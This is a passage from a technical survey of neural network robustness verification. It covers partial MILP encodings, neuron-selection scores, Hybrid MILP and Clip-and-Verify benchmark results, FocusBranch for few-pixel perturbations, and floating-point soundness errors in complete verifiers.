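| 10 | 22.5 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 42.1 | 1.15 |
| 29 | 373.1 | 1.00 |
| 116 (the maximum) | 3,300 | 0.90 |

Twenty binary variables gave about 70 per cent of the improvement available from all 116, in little more than 1 per cent of the time. The solver avoided most of the exponential growth up to about 20 variables, but not beyond 25.

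### Choosing the neurons

A partial MILP is useful only if it spends its binary variables on the right neurons. Liao and colleagues choose them by solving the ordinary linear program once for the neuron they want to bound, then checking where its solution departs from the real ReLUs. For a neuron in the layer just before the target, with weight w, the score is

w × (relaxed output − ReLU(relaxed input)).

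Suppose we want the maximum of 3y₁ − 5y₂, where both neurons have bounds of −1 and 1. The linear program maximizes y₁, perhaps reaching 0.5 at an input of 0, so the first neuron's score is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. It minimizes y₂, which puts y₂ on the graph of ReLU, so the second neuron's score is 0. Multiplying the size of the weight by the width of the bounds would instead give scores of 6 and 10, and would wrongly select the second neuron.

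For a neuron two layers back, the correction must pass through another ReLU. If the linear program has placed that ReLU on the sloping upper side of its triangle, the correction shrinks because it is multiplied by the slope U/(U − L). If the ReLU is on the line y = x, the correction passes through in full unless it turns the ReLU off. If the ReLU is at y = 0, the correction has no effect unless it is large enough to turn the ReLU on.

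Liao and colleagues prove that the score is at least as large as the true improvement from giving that one neuron a binary variable. A neuron with a score of 0 therefore cannot help on its own. It might still help in combination with others, because the solution of the linear program changes once other neurons have binary variables.

Liao and colleagues tested the choice on CNN-B-Adv, a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs and more than two million parameters. In its fourth layer, the new score needed four binary variables to reach a precision that took the weight-times-width rule 24. It needed ten to reach a precision that took a score adapted from branch-and-bound verifiers 22. The adapted score does not use the LP solution, so it has to treat every ReLU in between as if it were on its sloping side. These figures come from one image, but they report a similar pattern on others.

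Scores that identify good neurons to split do not necessarily give a good order for splitting them. With 45 binary variables, Gurobi took 252 seconds when it chose its own order and 448 seconds to reach the same bound when it had to follow the scores. The scores describe a single LP solution, which changes after each split.

### Many small programs

The full method, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds to settle the easy images. For the rest, it works through the network layer by layer, solving separate partial MILPs to bound each hidden neuron. On the fully connected networks, it uses 48 binary variables for each neuron in the second layer, 21 to 24 in the third, fewer in each later layer, and 14 to 17 for each output. It uses fewer in later layers because the programs grow with depth. On one image of the 5 × 100 network, these programs took 0.41 seconds each on average,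 and those within a layer can run in parallel.

The table gives the percentage of the first 100 test images that each verifier left undecided, meaning neither certified nor successfully attacked. Average seconds per image are in brackets. Refined β-CROWN, in the fourth column, computes bounds for early neurons with full MILPs before starting branch and bound. A dash means the verifier could not handle the network.

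| Network and radius | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, limit 2,000 s | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5 × 100, 0.026 | 500 | 50 (1,026) | 13 (92) | 13 (46) |
| MNIST 8 × 100, 0.026 | 800 | 58 (1,163) | 21 (102) | 15 (61) |
| MNIST 5 × 200, 0.015 | 1,000 | 46 (930) | 9 (80) | 8 (71) |
| MNIST 8 × 200, 0.015 | 1,600 | 54 (1,083) | 16 (83) | 8 (78) |
| MNIST 6 × 500, 0.035 | 3,000 | 50 (1,002) | — | 10 (402) |
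| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv, 2/255 | 16,634 | 20 (373) | — | 11 (417) |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, 8/255 | 107,496 | 0 (2) | — | 0 (2) |

Liao and colleagues also give 930 seconds for α,β-CROWN on the 8 × 100 network, so that time is uncertain.

On the 5 × 100 network, Hybrid MILP certified 77 per cent of the images, nearly twice as many as α,β-CROWN, in less than a twentieth of the time. Refined β-CROWN left the same share undecided as Hybrid MILP. Since Refined β-CROWN uses branch and bound for the final step, as α,β-CROWN does, loose hidden-layer bounds must have been a major reason α,β-CROWN certified fewer images. A separate test by Liao and colleagues supports this, since third-layer bounds on the same network were much tighter when the second-layer bounds came from partial MILPs instead of linear programs.

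In the table, going from five layers to eight at a fixed radius raised the undecided share for α,β-CROWN by 8 points at both width 100 and width 200. For refined β-CROWN the increases were 8 and 7 points, which Liao and colleagues attribute to its full MILPs covering a smaller fraction of the neurons as the network grows. For Hybrid MILP the share rose by 2 points at width 100 and did not rise at width 200. A difference of 2 points means little with 100 images and one trained network of each shape, but computing partly exact bounds in every layer seems to prevent most of the increase with depth.

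CNN-B-Adv required many more binary variables. Hybrid MILP used 200 for each neuron in the second layer, none in the third, and between 45 and 300 for each output. It certified 51 per cent of the images, compared with 42 per cent for α,β-CROWN and an upper limit of 62 per cent set by attacks. Each program took about one second on average, but one program for a difficult image took 609 seconds.

The ResNet has more than 200 times as many ReLUs as the 5 × 100 network, yet α,β-CROWN settled every image in two seconds. The ResNet was trained with certified bounds to make it easy to verify, which left it with an accuracy of only 29 per cent. α,β-CROWN verified every image that survived attack, 25 per cent of the total.

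### Earlier ways to encode part of a network

RefineZono, a 2019 verifier, combined fast bounds with exact encodings of early layers, and refined β-CROWN follows the same idea. The approach works only while a full MILP for a single neuron stays small, which limits refined β-CROWN to networks with about 2,000 ReLUs.

LayR, by Huang and colleagues (2020), encodes a window of consecutive layers and slides it forward through the network. This keeps each program small, but each window starts from separate bounds on its inputs and so loses the dependencies among them. According to Liao and colleagues, LayR gives binary variables only to neurons in the layer just before the target and ranks them by the weight-times-width rule. In their test on CNN-B-Adv, the bounds from this method stopped improving while still fairly loose, because more binary variables in the previous layer cannot correct errors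 from earlier layers.

Another method, by Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2023), repeatedly solves a program for the same output, adding binary variables each time. These programs cannot be solved in parallel, and Liao and colleagues put the method's practical limit at about 500 neurons.

Partial encodings are also useful for global robustness, which limits how much the output can change between any two nearby inputs in the whole domain. Nearly every ReLU is unstable over such a large region. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) encode two copies of the network, one for each input, and add constraints between matching neurons. They call this an interleaving twin-network encoding.

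A single neuron shows why the extra constraints matter. Suppose its pre-activation lies between −1 and 1 in both copies and differs by at most 0.1 between them. With a separate triangle relaxation for each copy, one can output 0 at an input of 0 while the other outputs 0.55 at an input of 0.1. The real outputs differ by at most 0.1, because ReLU never enlarges a difference. A direct constraint on the difference between the outputs removes this error without any binary variables.

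### Rules that shorten an exact search

A solver can also keep the full encoding and use the on/off rules of Botoeva and colleagues to skip patterns that the network cannot produce. To find a rule for two neurons in the same layer, they compute the range of each pre-activation value when the other is zero. Suppose two neurons compute v − 0.5 and v + 0.5, with v between −1 and 1. The first value is −1 when the second is zero, and the second is 1 when the first is zero. The first neuron can therefore be on only if the second is on, so the solver can skip the pattern in which only the first is on.

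For consecutive layers, they remove an earlier neuron's contribution from the interval bounds of a later one and check whether the later neuron becomes stable. This finds the rule described above, that r = ReLU(p − q) must be on when q is off. Turning q on does not determine r's state, because q's output can still be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only an off state in the earlier layer can therefore produce such a rule.

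Botoeva and colleagues search for rules while the solver is running, because more rules appear once some neurons have a fixed state. Suppose the solver has turned off a neuron with binary variable S and then finds that q can be off only if r is on. With Q and R as the binary variables of q and r, the new constraint is

Q + R + S ≥ 1.

In the current branch S = 0, so the rule applies. Wherever S = 1, the constraint excludes nothing, so the solver can safely keep it for the whole search.

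Venus's developers report that the verifier was at least ten times as fast as competing tools. It also splits the input region and uses symbolic bounds, so not all of the speedup comes from the rules.

### Updating hidden bounds after each split

Clip-and-Verify gives GPU-based branch and bound some of the benefit of recomputing hidden bounds. When the search turns a neuron off, its pre-activation value must be at most 0. Bound propagation has already produced a linear lower bound on that value in terms of the network's inputs, so this bound must also be at most 0. The split therefore gives a linear constraint on the inputs with almost no extra computation.

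Suppose two inputs v₁ and v₂ lie between −1 and 1, and a split requires v₁ + v₂ ≤ −1. Since neither input can be below −1, neither can be above 0. "Relaxed clipping" shrinks the input box to this smaller range. A hidden neuron with pre-activation value v₁ + v₂ + 0.5 then has an upper bound of 0.5 instead of 2.5. "Complete clipping" applies the constraint directly and gives an upper bound of −0.5, which proves that the neuron is off.

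With one constraint, complete clipping reduces to a single-variable problem that an algorithm can solve exactly by sorting. With several constraints, it adjusts one variable at a time. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, a round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy, even when limited to ten iterations.

The table shows how many properties two branch-and-bound verifiers proved with and without clipping. The benchmarks come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. The last column gives the upper limit on how many properties any verifier could prove.

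| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

On both larger benchmarks, clipping added more to β-CROWN than the cuts in BICCOS did. The combination still failed to prove 37 of the 168 possible properties on the CIFAR-100 benchmark.

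Clipping reduces the number of subproblems more reliably than it reduces running time. On one control benchmark, where the search splits the input region instead of neurons, complete clipping cut the subproblems by 96 per cent but the running time by only 27 per cent. On another benchmark, nn4sys, it halved the subproblems but nearly doubled the running time. It helped most on a large drone-control problem, where the search finished in about 29 hours with clipping but had not finished after three days without it.

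Clipping also appears to have narrowed the advantage of partial MILP on CNN-B-Adv. BICCOS with clipping certified 51.5 per cent of the images, against an attack-based upper bound of 65 per cent. That left 13.5 per cent undecided, compared with 11 per cent for Hybrid MILP. The test images differ, so the ranking could change on a common set. Zhou and colleagues did not test the small fully connected MNIST networks on which Hybrid MILP had its largest advantage.

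α,β-CROWN, with Clip-and-Verify included, won VNN-COMP in 2025. Liao and colleagues record that it had also won the previous four competitions, and that PyRAT, Marabou and NNenum took the next three places in 2024. They caution that the competition mostly uses problems that a verifier can solve within tens of seconds, with a typical limit of 300. Its results therefore reveal little about problems like the 5 × 100 network, where α,β-CROWN gained only 5 points from an increase in the limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds.

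### MILP for the subproblems that remain

The exact encoding can do well on small subproblems even where it fails on the original problem. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) verifies robustness when an attacker may change a few pixels to any allowed value. If the attacker may change five pixels in a 28 × 28 image, there are about 2.4 trillion sets of pixels to consider.

FocusBranch splits the problem by the location of the changed pixels. It can start from a case in which two particular pixels are changed and the rest of the set is left open. If bound propagation proves this case, the proof covers every larger set that contains the two pixels. Otherwise FocusBranch fixes another location and tries again. It can also begin with larger groups of pixels and divide them. If bound propagation still fails after all the locations are fixed, FocusBranch passes the remaining problem to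 a MILP solver, which only has to consider the values of those few pixels.

Deng and colleagues compared FocusBranch with a single MILP for the whole problem, for budgets of three to six pixels. FocusBranch verified 1,599 cases on fully connected networks, compared with 1,245 for the single MILP, and 1,200 on convolutional networks, where the single MILP verified none. FocusBranch needed the MILP solver for only 7.4 per cent of all the cases it verified.

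MILP was a good choice where FocusBranch needed an exact solver. When Deng and colleagues replaced Gurobi with α,β-CROWN for these last subproblems, verification became ten times slower on average. They tested this only on their smallest network, which has 384 neurons, with a budget of three pixels, and the result could be different on larger networks. On their largest network, with 34,688 neurons, bound propagation was so loose that FocusBranch relied heavily on MILP even with three pixels.

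### Errors in nominally exact verifiers

Rounding can make even a complete verifier wrong, because most use floating-point numbers. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the computer cannot store 10¹⁶ + 1 and rounds it to 10¹⁶. In a network with very large weights, a term can therefore be present in real arithmetic but missing from the floating-point calculation, or the reverse.

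Researchers have built networks in which such rounding makes a complete verifier certify a false property. They have also found adversarial images for ordinary trained networks inside regions that a complete verifier had certified. The errors here are tiny, but they matter when the true margin is close to zero. The order of additions can also change the result, so a proof about one implementation of a network may not hold for the same weights on different hardware.

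Numerical errors can cause false alarms or false proofs, depending on their direction. MILP solvers usually accept a binary variable that is within a small tolerance of 0 or 1. If the tolerance is 10⁻⁵ and a neuron's upper bound is 1,000, the constraint y ≤ U·a lets a neuron that should be off output up to 0.01. This admits extra solutions, so it can cause a false alarm, which a user can detect by running the network on the reported input. An error that removes real solutions, such as a lower bound rounded upwards, can produce a false proof, which leaves no counterexample to check. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up prevents such errors in the bounds, but reduces precision and speed somewhat.

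Programming faults can have the same effect. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, a bound propagation library, reported some cases as verified although other tools had found adversarial examples for them. The method is sound, but the code for few-pixel perturbations assumed that every input lies between 0 and 1, and some of the networks used a different input scale.
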